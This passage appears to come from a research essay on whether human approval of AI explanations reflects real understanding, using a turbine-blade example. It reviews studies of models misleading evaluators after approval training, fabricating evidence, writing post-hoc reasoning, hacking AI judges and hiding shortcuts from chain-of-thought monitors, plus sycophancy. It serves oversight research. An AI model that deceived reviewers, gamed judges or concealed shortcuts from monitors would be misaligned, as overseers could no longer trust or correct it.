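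That result assumes that the reward ignores an attribute completely and that the agent cares only about the reward. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, relax the second assumption. Their agent gives weight λ to the evaluation and weight 1 − λ to what its developers really want. They prove that it never puts more than the ideal effort into an unevaluated quality, and usually puts in less. They take the core of this from Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 work on employees who neglect the parts of a job that are hard to measure.

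The effect can be large even when the agent puts half its weight on helping the engineers. Suppose a ten-page explanation covers a design's strengths and its weak spots. Both are equally valuable to the engineers, and the value of each grows with the square root of the pages it gets, so the ideal split is five and five. If raters reward only the pages on strengths and λ is 0.5, the weak spots get two pages. At a λ of 0.9, they get about a tenth of a page.

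In this example, a longer explanation would still devote more pages in total to weak spots. A more capable system could easily write a hundred pages, but the engineers would still have only an hour to read them.

### Three products of the same pressure

Training a model for human approval can lead it to give a simplified but true explanation, made-up reasoning for a right answer, or a convincing argument for a wrong one. Each affects the measured tax differently.

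A simplified but true account leaves out only details that don't affect the point at issue. For example, the engineers read that the channels send the coolest air to the hottest part of the blade. The real flow is more complicated, but the blade does survive because of this cooling. If the account helps the engineers find errors, the design deserves its legibility score, and a low measured tax is correct.

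The blade can work even when the explanation for it is made up and wrong. The company then loses no performance by accepting the blade, so the measured tax is low, but the engineers' approval gave the company no protection.

If the explanation for a wrong answer is convincing, reviewers will approve a flawed blade. Unless the experimenters know the right answers, they will count the blade as both legible and successful until it fails.

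Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a small example of a model describing steps it didn't take. Researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, so approval training needn't be the cause.

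Carrying the 1 still proves that the sum is 95, and anyone can check it. The model's explanation misdescribes how it got the answer but gives a sound argument for it. For a legibility requirement, the harmful made-up derivations are those that also fail to support the answer. Kim and Lee's separate translator could write sound or unsound ones, since it only had to keep the solver's final answer and convince a verifier.

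The reverse can also happen, when an explanation describes the AI system accurately but doesn't explain what the system models. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that a reliable model matches a phenomenon's outcomes and a faithful explanation matches the model, but neither establishes that the model works as the phenomenon does. A perfectly faithful account of how the design system chose its channels might show the engineers which patterns it relied on but not what keeps the metal cool. Oh and Jin conclude that such an account can suggest how the blade might work, but that showing how it actually works requires outside evidence, such as experiments on the blade.

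Models can also build a case for a wrong answer without being trained to do so. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a hard mathematics problem with an incorrect hint, it sometimes worked backwards from the hinted answer to find intermediate steps that led to it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. They then altered that activity to push the model towards a wrong answer. Some of the reasoning it went on to write used false premises, some used true premises that didn't support the conclusion, and many cases had both faults. These experiments show that models can write support for an answer they have already settled on, but not that the result fools people or that approval training makes it more common.

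### The human simulator and the direct translator

If training rewards whatever people judge to be right, a system can do well by predicting people's judgements. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety organization Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary security system that protects a diamond. An AI model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, people judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

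To predict the video correctly, the model must in some sense represent the fact that the plan involves tampering. The developers therefore add a "reporter", a component that has access to the model's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases where people can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in cases where people can't.

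Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- The direct translator takes what the model has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video, and gives that as its answer.

In the simple cases, people believe the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers. When a plan would fool the people watching, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

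Mistakes in the training data favour the human simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong, the simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while the translator matches only 980. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because their problem remains even when every label is right. They also considered having one person plan the tampering and label the result, so that the labelled data includes cases that fool other people. But a reporter could pass this training by simulating a more careful human, and would still fail on tampering that no human could understand.

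Later proposals had a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, since an honest reporter's answers should contain information that the video doesn't reveal. A dishonest reporter could get the same reward by picking at random among the situations that fit the video. When simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, this strategy is also simpler and faster than answering honestly.

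The evidence is purely theoretical. Christiano and colleagues look for strategies that work in the worst case, so they reject a strategy as soon as they can describe a plausible case where it fails. They say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. They show that good performance on cases people can judge doesn't guarantee honesty on the rest, but they don't estimate how often dishonesty would result.

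Suppose the new turbine blade has a weak spot where two channels meet, and the engineers would miss it. A direct translator would report the weak spot, but a human simulator would report that the joint is sound, because the engineers would conclude that themselves. They would find its answers sensible and approve the blade. An explainer trained on approval might go further, because it writes the text that the engineers read and can change their beliefs as well as predict them.

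### True statements, selectively chosen

An explanation can mislead without containing anything false. A thought experiment from the debate about legible reasoning uses AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. AlphaGo searches through possible sequences of moves and uses a neural network to estimate how promising a position is. People can follow the search, but the network's estimate comes from an enormous number of past games, and nobody can trace it back to particular ones.

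Suppose a player asks why a position is good for White. Programmers could easily modify AlphaGo to find and show a few continuations that match the network's evaluation. Every move would be legal, White would win each game, and the player might well be convinced, but they would have only a superficial idea of why the program rated the position highly.

Suppose a position has 1,000 reasonable continuations. The program can display five that White wins, whether White wins 600 of them or only 300. The player sees the same kind of evidence whether the verdict is right or wrong, so that evidence shouldn't change the player's mind.

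The Go master in the example could meet a legibility requirement in two ways. One is to play only the moves that are easiest to justify. The master will then play worse, and that loss is a true legibility tax. The other is to play the best move and look for a justification afterward, which doesn't weaken the master's play, so an observer who accepts the justification will measure a tax of zero.

A simple improvement is to let the player choose the continuations. The player asks what happens after a different move, and the program plays it out. This takes more computation, and the player still has to work out the general lesson, but the program can no longer show only the games that support its verdict.

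### Telling a simplification from an invention

Nobody could use an explanation that included every detail, so omission alone can't make an explanation deceptive. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends this point against what he calls the rationalization objection. Many methods explain a complex AI model by building a simpler one that imitates it. The objection is that the simpler model gives only a rationalization, because it works differently from the original and sometimes makes different predictions. Fleisher replies that idealized models in science also misrepresent what they describe, yet scientists gain real understanding from them.

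Some idealizations mislead, however. *SIDEs*, by the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2024), contrasts a harmless idealization with a misleading one. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they didn't interact. At low pressure and high temperature, their interactions hardly affect the result, so the law explains the gas's behaviour well. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This simplified the computation but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the assumption was later dropped. On the theory of idealization that Sullivan applies, a good simplification distorts only what makes no difference to the result.

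This suggests a two-part test. The first part is to put back what the explanation left out and see whether it still holds. When physicists add particle interactions to the ideal gas law in increasing detail, each correction at low pressure is smaller than the last, so the explanation holds. The simplified account of nitrogen from roads fails because letting the nitrogen travel further would change who is to blame.

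The second part is to change something the explanation names as a cause and see whether the result changes as predicted. If the blade stays cool because the channels fork near the tip, closing one fork should heat the tip. Such predictions from a made-up explanation should be right only by luck or because whoever wrote it already knew the results.

The engineers should make these predictions without help from the AI system. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, value simplified models for a similar reason, because they let a trained person predict what a complex system will do, see how it might break and answer "what if" questions unaided. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, also treat understanding as a set of abilities. A second group of engineers who have seen only the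 drawings should make the same predictions, since experts can often guess what closing a channel would do. Someone other than the AI system should choose the changes, for the same reason that the Go player should choose the continuations.

The test needs a simulation, an experiment or some other source of results that doesn't depend on the explanation, and it can't detect a flaw that none of the chosen changes would expose. The schoolbook account of 36 + 59 would pass as an explanation of addition, because its method gives the right total for any other pair of numbers, but it would fail as an explanation of how Claude adds, since Anthropic's researchers found that Claude uses two parallel paths.

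If the manufacturer also plants flaws in some designs, it can estimate b. If engineers expect to catch 90% of the flaws but catch only 75%, b is 0.15. The manufacturer can then look for designs on which they do catch 90%, and measure how much worse those designs perform.

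## Whether approval training makes errors more convincing

If premise 2 is right, approval training should increase b, the gap between the share of errors that reviewers expect to catch and the share they do catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested something close to this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) and found a large effect. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for approval training.) Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found faults in how the models had been trained, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The human results are still valid as measurements, but the faults make it much less clear what caused them.

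### The test on human evaluators

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: true correctness, the approval of a person with limited time, and the training reward, an automatic stand-in for that approval. They hypothesized that a model trained on the stand-in would learn tricks that also work on people, so that approval would rise without a rise in correctness.

They tried this on two tasks. In the first, a model answered questions about passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, it chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, a model wrote Python programs for algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

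For the passages, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the replies of two chatbots. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for them. A pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The correlation between this rule and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

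Thirty-five freelancers evaluated answers about the passages, and 10 engineering and computer science students evaluated the programs. The freelancers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts, and the researchers had already dropped applicants who just went along with the model. No evaluator knew whether an output came from before or after training.

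| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the rise.

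Greater leniency towards all answers doesn't by itself explain the evaluators' higher false positive rate on the passages, because wrong verdicts also became more common overall. About half the answers were right, so extra leniency would have prevented roughly as many wrong verdicts as it caused. With the task-specific reward model, 58.5% of verdicts were wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin and means that people approved wrong answers more often than right ones.

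These figures give a value for b. Before training, the evaluators withheld approval from 53% to 70% of the wrong outputs, depending on the task and reward. After training, they withheld it from 30% to 52%. A company that had measured its reviewers' catch rate on the old model and still relied on it for the new one would have a b of 0.18 to 0.24. In the invented turbine example, a b of 0.25 made a tax of 30 points look like 5.

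### How the errors got through

Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other. After training, the model defended the same answer throughout, and the made-up evidence fit its argument. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic journals with fabricated economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

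The programs matter more for the legibility tax, because training made them harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators stopped following the logic and relied on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. An experimenter who measured legibility by approval would have scored the trained model's programs as more legible than the earlier model's.

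Carelessness doesn't explain the result. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for most evaluators in every condition, with the share ranging from 71% to 90%.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness went up, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the stand-in rewards. Because the kind of training was the same and the reward was different, this suggests that the stand-in rewards made wrong answers more convincing.

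On the programs, the control left evaluators more confident and better calibrated. On the passages, however, its arguments were mostly unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them, and evaluators often said they were unsure about correct answers. A company that required approval before using an answer would lose some of this model's extra accuracy, and might well prefer the more persuasive model.

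The researchers tried one automatic check, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this study.

### What the training left out

Chandna and colleagues reran the code for the passages with the general reward model, intending to build on the experiment. As in the original, the training reward rose while accuracy fell. But their models had learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. When they looked for the reason, they found that the models had not been shown most of each passage during training.

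The code cut the text given to the model at 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and found that about 86 to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered with certainty. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument.

A model in that position can't learn to be right because it lacks the facts it needs. A reward model without access to the story can distinguish true arguments from false ones only by how they sound, so training will improve how the arguments sound. Chandna and colleagues therefore argue that the experiment, which the original paper presented as ordinary approval training, is closer to a deliberate set-up for producing misleading models.

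They also write that the paper never mentions these restrictions. That is slightly unfair for the reward models, because an appendix table lists the task-specific reward model's inputs and the passage isn't among them. But the table also omits the passage from the inputs of the model being trained, so hardly any reader would have taken the omission as a disclosure.

The programming task had milder faults. The code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to follow.

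In their repaired version, Chandna and colleagues gave the whole story to both the model and the general reward model. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, though their appendix describes a rise from 36% to 70%. In the original experiment, accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%. The training reward rose in both experiments, but in the repaired version it rose because the model was right more often.

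This is strong evidence against the original explanation, but it covers only one of the three conditions. The researchers didn't rerun the task-specific reward model or train any programming models, and they didn't show any outputs to people. So nobody knows whether evaluators would have been better or worse at catching the errors in the remaining 28% of answers. They could have been worse, because a model that is usually right and argues well may be very convincing when it is wrong.

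The repaired reward model's task was also easier than that of most human raters. It was told to decide whether the answer was correct, and that quotations matching the story word for word would be marked as verified. This made it similar to a diligent checker who can search the source. The rerun shows that training against such a checker can greatly improve accuracy, but it is little evidence about training against raters who skim.

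According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that truncation and limited information are part of any realistic human evaluation. This is a reasonable defence for the reward model, because real raters often don't have time to read a long source, and their approval then depends on how an answer sounds. The defence is weaker for the model's own input, where truncation is a fault to fix before drawing conclusions from the results.

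None of this changes the human measurements, in which people with the passage in front of them approved far more wrong answers after the training than before it. But the study can't establish how often approval training has this effect when the model has the facts it needs. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the reported effects are probably much too large.

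### Whether hidden information is to blame

The experiment's faults might seem to support the argument. If models become persuasive when the judge can't see what makes an answer right, then the truncation accidentally recreated the conditions for reviewing superhuman work, where human reviewers can't see it either.

One further run by Chandna and colleagues seems to count against the idea that hiding the story from the reward model is enough to produce reward hacking, meaning the exploitation of flaws in a reward. They kept the newer model and the reasoning step but brought back the truncation, and again hid the story from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but they report that reward hacking had already disappeared.

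However, they count a run as reward hacking only if the training reward rises and accuracy falls. Accuracy on a two-way choice can't fall much when the model is already guessing. Even in the original experiment, it fell about two points, from 52% to 50%. When reward rises, a run that counts as hacking therefore differs from one that doesn't only by a small drop in accuracy.

It matters more whether the training reward rose in that run. According to a note on the figure showing all the runs, the reward rose over training, with no exception given for this one. If it did rise, the model learned to score higher with the judge without becoming more accurate, as premise 2 predicts. But the higher reward could also come from a harmless change such as better formatting. Without human evaluators, there's no way to tell whether the arguments became more persuasive, so the run neither confirms nor refutes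 the tempting inference.

The inference has a second weakness. In the broken experiment, both the model and its judge were in the dark. An AI system that designs turbine blades beyond human ability would presumably know a good deal about whether they will crack, and only the engineers would be ignorant. The runs so far cover two of the four possible combinations:

| | Reward model sees the story | Reward model doesn't see it |
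|---|---|---|
| Model sees the story | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% | Not tested |
| Model sees a fragment | Not tested | Accuracy near 50% |

Superhuman work belongs in the top right, where the outcome would depend on whether true answers are easier to argue for than false ones. Suppose a judge who hasn't seen the story approves 70% of the best arguments for right answers and 60% of the best arguments for wrong ones. A model that can identify the right answer will then get the most approval by arguing for it, and approval training will teach it to do so. If the wrong answer sounds more natural and the figures are 55% and 65%, the same training will teach the model to argue for the wrong answer. A model that has seen only a fragment of the story can't respond to either difference, because it can't identify the right answer.

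So we can't extrapolate from the existing runs to superhuman work in either direction. Filling this gap wouldn't be expensive for an AI company. Each of the repaired runs took about three days on eight graphics processors, and the human evaluations in the original study took 150 hours.

### Training against AI judges

When no simple rule can check an answer, developers often use another language model as the judge. Experiments with model judges can't show that people are persuadable, but researchers can repeat them many times and compare the judge's verdicts with known answers.

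*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), which describes small models that learned from a larger model's verdicts, comes closest to the case of a persuasive explanation. The judge accepted one solution that was fluent up to the last line, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A model with 1.5 billion parameters became no more accurate when the judge's verdict was the reward, but gained 5.4 points when the reward was true correctness. The control by Wen and colleagues showed the same contrast. An even smaller model made no detectable gain with either reward, so the judge may not have been the obstacle there.

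A judge's weakness does no damage until the model finds it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied crude weaknesses, such as judges that accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as the solution to a mathematics problem. Training can reinforce such an answer only if the model happens to write it and the judge then accepts it. If the model writes N answers in each training step, a share p of them follow the pattern, and the judge accepts the pattern with probability f, the expected number of rewarded answers per step is

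N × p × f

which Lyu and colleagues call the pattern's exposure. They used 256 answers per step. To take invented figures, a pattern that makes up 1% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3. One that makes up 4% and fools the judge only 40% of the time has an exposure of about 4.1, so the model should exploit it first.

Models came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, as predicted, they first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most readily came first in only six.

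Every one of these cases involved hard problems. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem, and if the judge accepts a share a of the group, each accepted answer gets a weight of

√(7(1 − a) / 8a)

An accepted answer gets a weight of about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only about 0.5 if the judge accepts six of them. Honest successes are rare on hard problems, so a trick that gets an answer accepted on a hard problem has much more influence on what the model learns than one that works on an easy problem.

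These loopholes were artificial. The researchers had to plant the strings by fine-tuning, and models without planted strings didn't exploit the judge within 300 steps. An engineer also wouldn't approve a blade because of a string like a single bracket. But the models without planted strings were protected only because they almost never wrote such strings, whereas language models write fluent errors all the time. The judge in this study could reject most fluent errors by comparing the final answer with a reference answer. Reviewers have no reference answer for work that nobody else could have done. By the formula, plausible errors should then have a high exposure even if reviewers catch most of them, although Lyu and colleagues didn't test this.

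Adding a second AI judge may not help much. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict learned to produce adversarial outputs. These outputs scored well with a stronger judge and on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark that relies on an AI judge. Two language models can share a weakness, so finding a low legibility tax again with a second judge is weaker evidence than it seems.

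### Clean reasoning and hidden shortcuts

A training reward can also make text look better by removing what a reviewer would object to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident of this kind at Google. Google meant to penalize shortcuts, which are ways to score well without properly doing the task, in a model's work, but the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

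In a small run that contributed to no production model, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Over the same period, features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The penalty probably caused the drop in mentions, because they stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning. Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

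If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. A company that monitored the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement despite these increases.

*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found a similar effect in toy experiments, where penalizing a model's output for admitting to cheating also removed the admission from its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses how Anthropic accidentally trained on models' written reasoning.

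No human rated the text in Google's run, and there's no sign that the model learned to argue for anything. The run supports one part of premise 2, that pressure on how an explanation looks can change its appearance without improving what lies behind it. For the turbine engineers, the equivalent would be a report with the paragraph about an untested joint removed without notice.

### Users as raters

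Chandna and colleagues distinguish annotators, whom developers recruit to judge outputs, from users, who rate replies while using a product. They doubt that the original experiment shows much about training on annotators' ratings, but they accept that training on user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025 because the model had become excessively agreeable. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. This happened in a product with hundreds of millions of users, so it was not an artifact of a laboratory set-up. But an agreeable reply doesn't necessarily make an error harder to spot, and the incident doesn't show whether people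 understood less.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) looked at misleading language directly, comparing a model's replies to several sets of prompts, including one called Marketplace, before and after approval training. After training, more than 80% of replies got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On Marketplace, all four kinds of misleading language the researchers counted became much more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which is misleading people with statements that are true. Satisfaction and misleading language rose together, as premise 2 would predict, though these counts don't measure how many readers were misled.

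The turbine engineers don't fit clearly into either kind of rater. The company asks them to check the design, which makes them annotators. But they also want to finish the project, and if the supplier trains the next version on their approvals, those approvals work like a thumbs-up. Mitchell and colleagues warned about this feedback loop, and user feedback is the closest thing to it in practice.

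### What premise 2 can rest on

The evidence best supports a conditional version of premise 2, that approval can rise faster than people's ability to catch errors when whoever gives the reward can't see those errors. The programming experiment is the strongest support with human judges. Its reward was a weak check that resembled what people really do, and the false positive rate rose by 18 points. Training on the full set of tests misled people much less. The experiment's faults were milder than those of the question-answering task, but nobody has repeated it without them. The rises of 23 and 24 points on the question-answering passages are not a sound estimate of the effect's size in ordinary training.

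The simple selection model in the previous section gives a reason to expect approval training to make errors more convincing in other settings too, but the size of the effect depends on how well the rater can check the work. When the reward model could read the story, accuracy rose by 23 points. Anyone who disputes a low measured legibility tax on these grounds therefore has to show that the raters, or the model standing in for them, couldn't check the work they were approving.

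Even then, a gap in comprehension would be partly an inference. The evaluators in these experiments judged whether outputs were right, but weren't asked to predict a new case or solve a related problem, so the experiments don't show how much they learned from the explanations they approved.

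## Felt understanding and demonstrated understanding

The easiest way to measure legibility is to ask people whether they understood. Bhambri and colleagues did this by having 100 people rate chains of thought, and the turbine manufacturer does much the same when it collects its engineers' signatures. Such ratings are a good measure of legibility only if felt understanding rises and falls with demonstrated understanding. For more than twenty years, psychologists have studied how much the two diverge, and several recent experiments concern explanations of AI systems.

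### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's belief that they can explain how something works in more detail than they really can. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of how memory relates to the illusion, describes their procedure. Rozenblit and Keil taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, the ratings were lower.

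The drop was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since found the illusion in children and in experts. The turbine engineers need to understand a mechanism in the cooling channel, so they may be prone to the illusion too, despite their expertise.

Overconfidence may not explain the whole drop. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people sometimes answer an easier question than the one on the form. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio waves work. A participant might likewise rate their understanding of zippers highly because they know how to use one. If so, a more precise question might get a more accurate answer. An engineer who signs a form saying "I understand this blade"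 may mean only that they know how to install and run it.

Rozenblit and Keil's participants gave their first ratings before reading any explanation, so the experiment shows how badly people judge the knowledge they already have, but not how an explanation changes that judgement. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get, because people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up.

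### Jargon and satisfaction

In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) tested how explanations affect people's ratings in nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some of the explanations were circular, meaning they only restated what needed explaining. For example, one explained why candy gives off sparks when crushed by saying that crushing candy can produce visible light. Another version added that charged leptons collide and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves.

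Adding jargon to the circular explanations raised people's satisfaction with them by 0.68 points on the rating scale. It didn't raise the same people's ratings of comprehensibility, and replacing plain words with jargon lowered those ratings. When an explanation was already complete, adding jargon had no detectable effect on satisfaction and lowered comprehensibility.

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that people notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the technical term fills it. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so participants can't have been learning anything from the terms. The assumption can be reasonable, because some expert usually knows what a term means, but it would be wrong for a design that no expert understands.

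The result also shows how much the wording of a legibility test matters. An experimenter would have overrated circular jargon by asking how satisfying an explanation was, but not by asking how comprehensible it was. Approval training is probably closer to asking about satisfaction, since raters usually just choose the output they prefer.

Two tasks substantially reduced the advantage of jargon in satisfaction ratings but did not eliminate it. In one experiment, participants tried to answer a follow-up question that they could only get right from a complete explanation. In another, participants tried to explain the phenomenon themselves. The published estimates imply that the follow-up question cut the advantage from about 0.95 points to 0.55, and that explaining cut it from about 1.1 points to 0.5.

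In an exploratory analysis, Cruz and Lombrozo looked more closely at 374 people who had written good explanations. After reading jargon, these people left it out of their own explanations 78% of the time. Other participants then rated the explanations. When people had dropped the jargon, their initial estimates of how well they could explain didn't reliably match the ratings. Their estimates began to match the ratings only after they had tried to explain.

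But those other participants also gave better ratings to explanations that kept the jargon. So asking the turbine engineers to explain the blade in their own words would be a useful check on their understanding, provided the listener knows enough not to be impressed by the same terms.

### Predicting an AI system's decisions

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, compared ratings with performance directly, in a task where participants couldn't rely on common sense or prior knowledge. Each of the 200 participants saw a series of jagged lines, each 200 points long, and predicted whether an AI system would label each one A or B. The researchers added a 30-point-wide peak at a random place in every A line, and a valley of the same width at a random place in every B line. The rest of the line had bumps of similar size, so participants needed the explanation,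 a coloured band showing which part of the line had determined the label.

The band was in exactly the right place for a quarter of the participants. For the others, the researchers shifted it to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of the peak or valley. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the labels of 20 new ones without feedback.

Participants predicted 69.0% of the labels correctly when the explanations were fully correct, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They predicted 62.5% correctly when the explanations were 85% correct, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. The difference between 100% and 85% correctness may have been due to chance, but participants clearly did worse with explanations that were 70% correct than with either.

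Felt understanding fell much less than demonstrated understanding. With fully correct explanations, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI system worked, and 45% predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly. Agreement was 40% when explanations were 70% correct and 37% when they were 55% correct. That is about 38 of the 98 people in those two conditions, and none of the 98 predicted more than 15 labels correctly. If 16 correct labels count as understanding, the share who felt they understood exceeded the share who did by 14 points with fully correct explanations and by 39 points with the less correct ones.

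Average ratings were still somewhat higher for better explanations, so they ranked good explanations above poor ones but understated the difference. Individual ratings were much worse at showing which participants had understood. Among participants with fully correct explanations, the correlation between ratings and prediction accuracy was between 0.28 and 0.43, depending on the question. In the other groups, it was mostly close to zero.

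Prediction is also an imperfect measure of understanding. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 16 labels with fully correct explanations, 12 correctly described the pattern the AI system used, 9 described a wrong one, and 2 described none. Luck is unlikely to explain the nine people's scores, because a guesser has only about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. They may have learned to use the coloured band without grasping the rule, or been unable to put the rule into words. The difference could matter a great deal to a turbine engineer, because someone who can predict a blade's behaviour in familiar conditions but is wrong about the reason may be badly wrong in unfamiliar ones.

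Baer and colleagues gave every participant some explanation, so they can't tell whether the poor ones misled people or just didn't help. Their AI system was also imaginary and always right, so participants never had to notice a mistake, which is what overseers most need to do.

### A placebo explanation

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that the other studies lack, a placebo explanation. The study used a model that forecast a French household's weekly electricity consumption and a standard method for calculating how much each input raised or lowered a forecast. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned those numbers into short explanations. An earlier study had chosen this set-up because its explanations scored highly for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility.

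The researchers then measured performance on five tasks, with and without the explanations, in 2,730 judgements. The same two language models made all the judgements, standing in for non-expert readers, so the results are evidence about how language models respond to explanations and only suggest how people might.

| Task | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
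| The same task, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% (45.8% with placebo) |
| Predict how the forecast changes when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after five examples, with or without explanations | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Spot forecasts made from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the explanations were useless. In the third row, for example, the results are compatible with anything from a one-fifth reduction in the odds of a right answer to more than a doubling. In most of the tasks, the judges also had the numbers that the explanation put into words. A person who can't read such numbers might gain more from the words than a language model does.

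The placebo was an explanation written for a different week. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. Taken at face value, the irrelevant text produced almost two thirds of the increase that the real explanation did. But the placebo's effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the difference between the placebo and the real explanation was not significant either (p = 0.12). The experiment found no evidence that an explanation's content affected confidence, though it was too small to rule out an effect.

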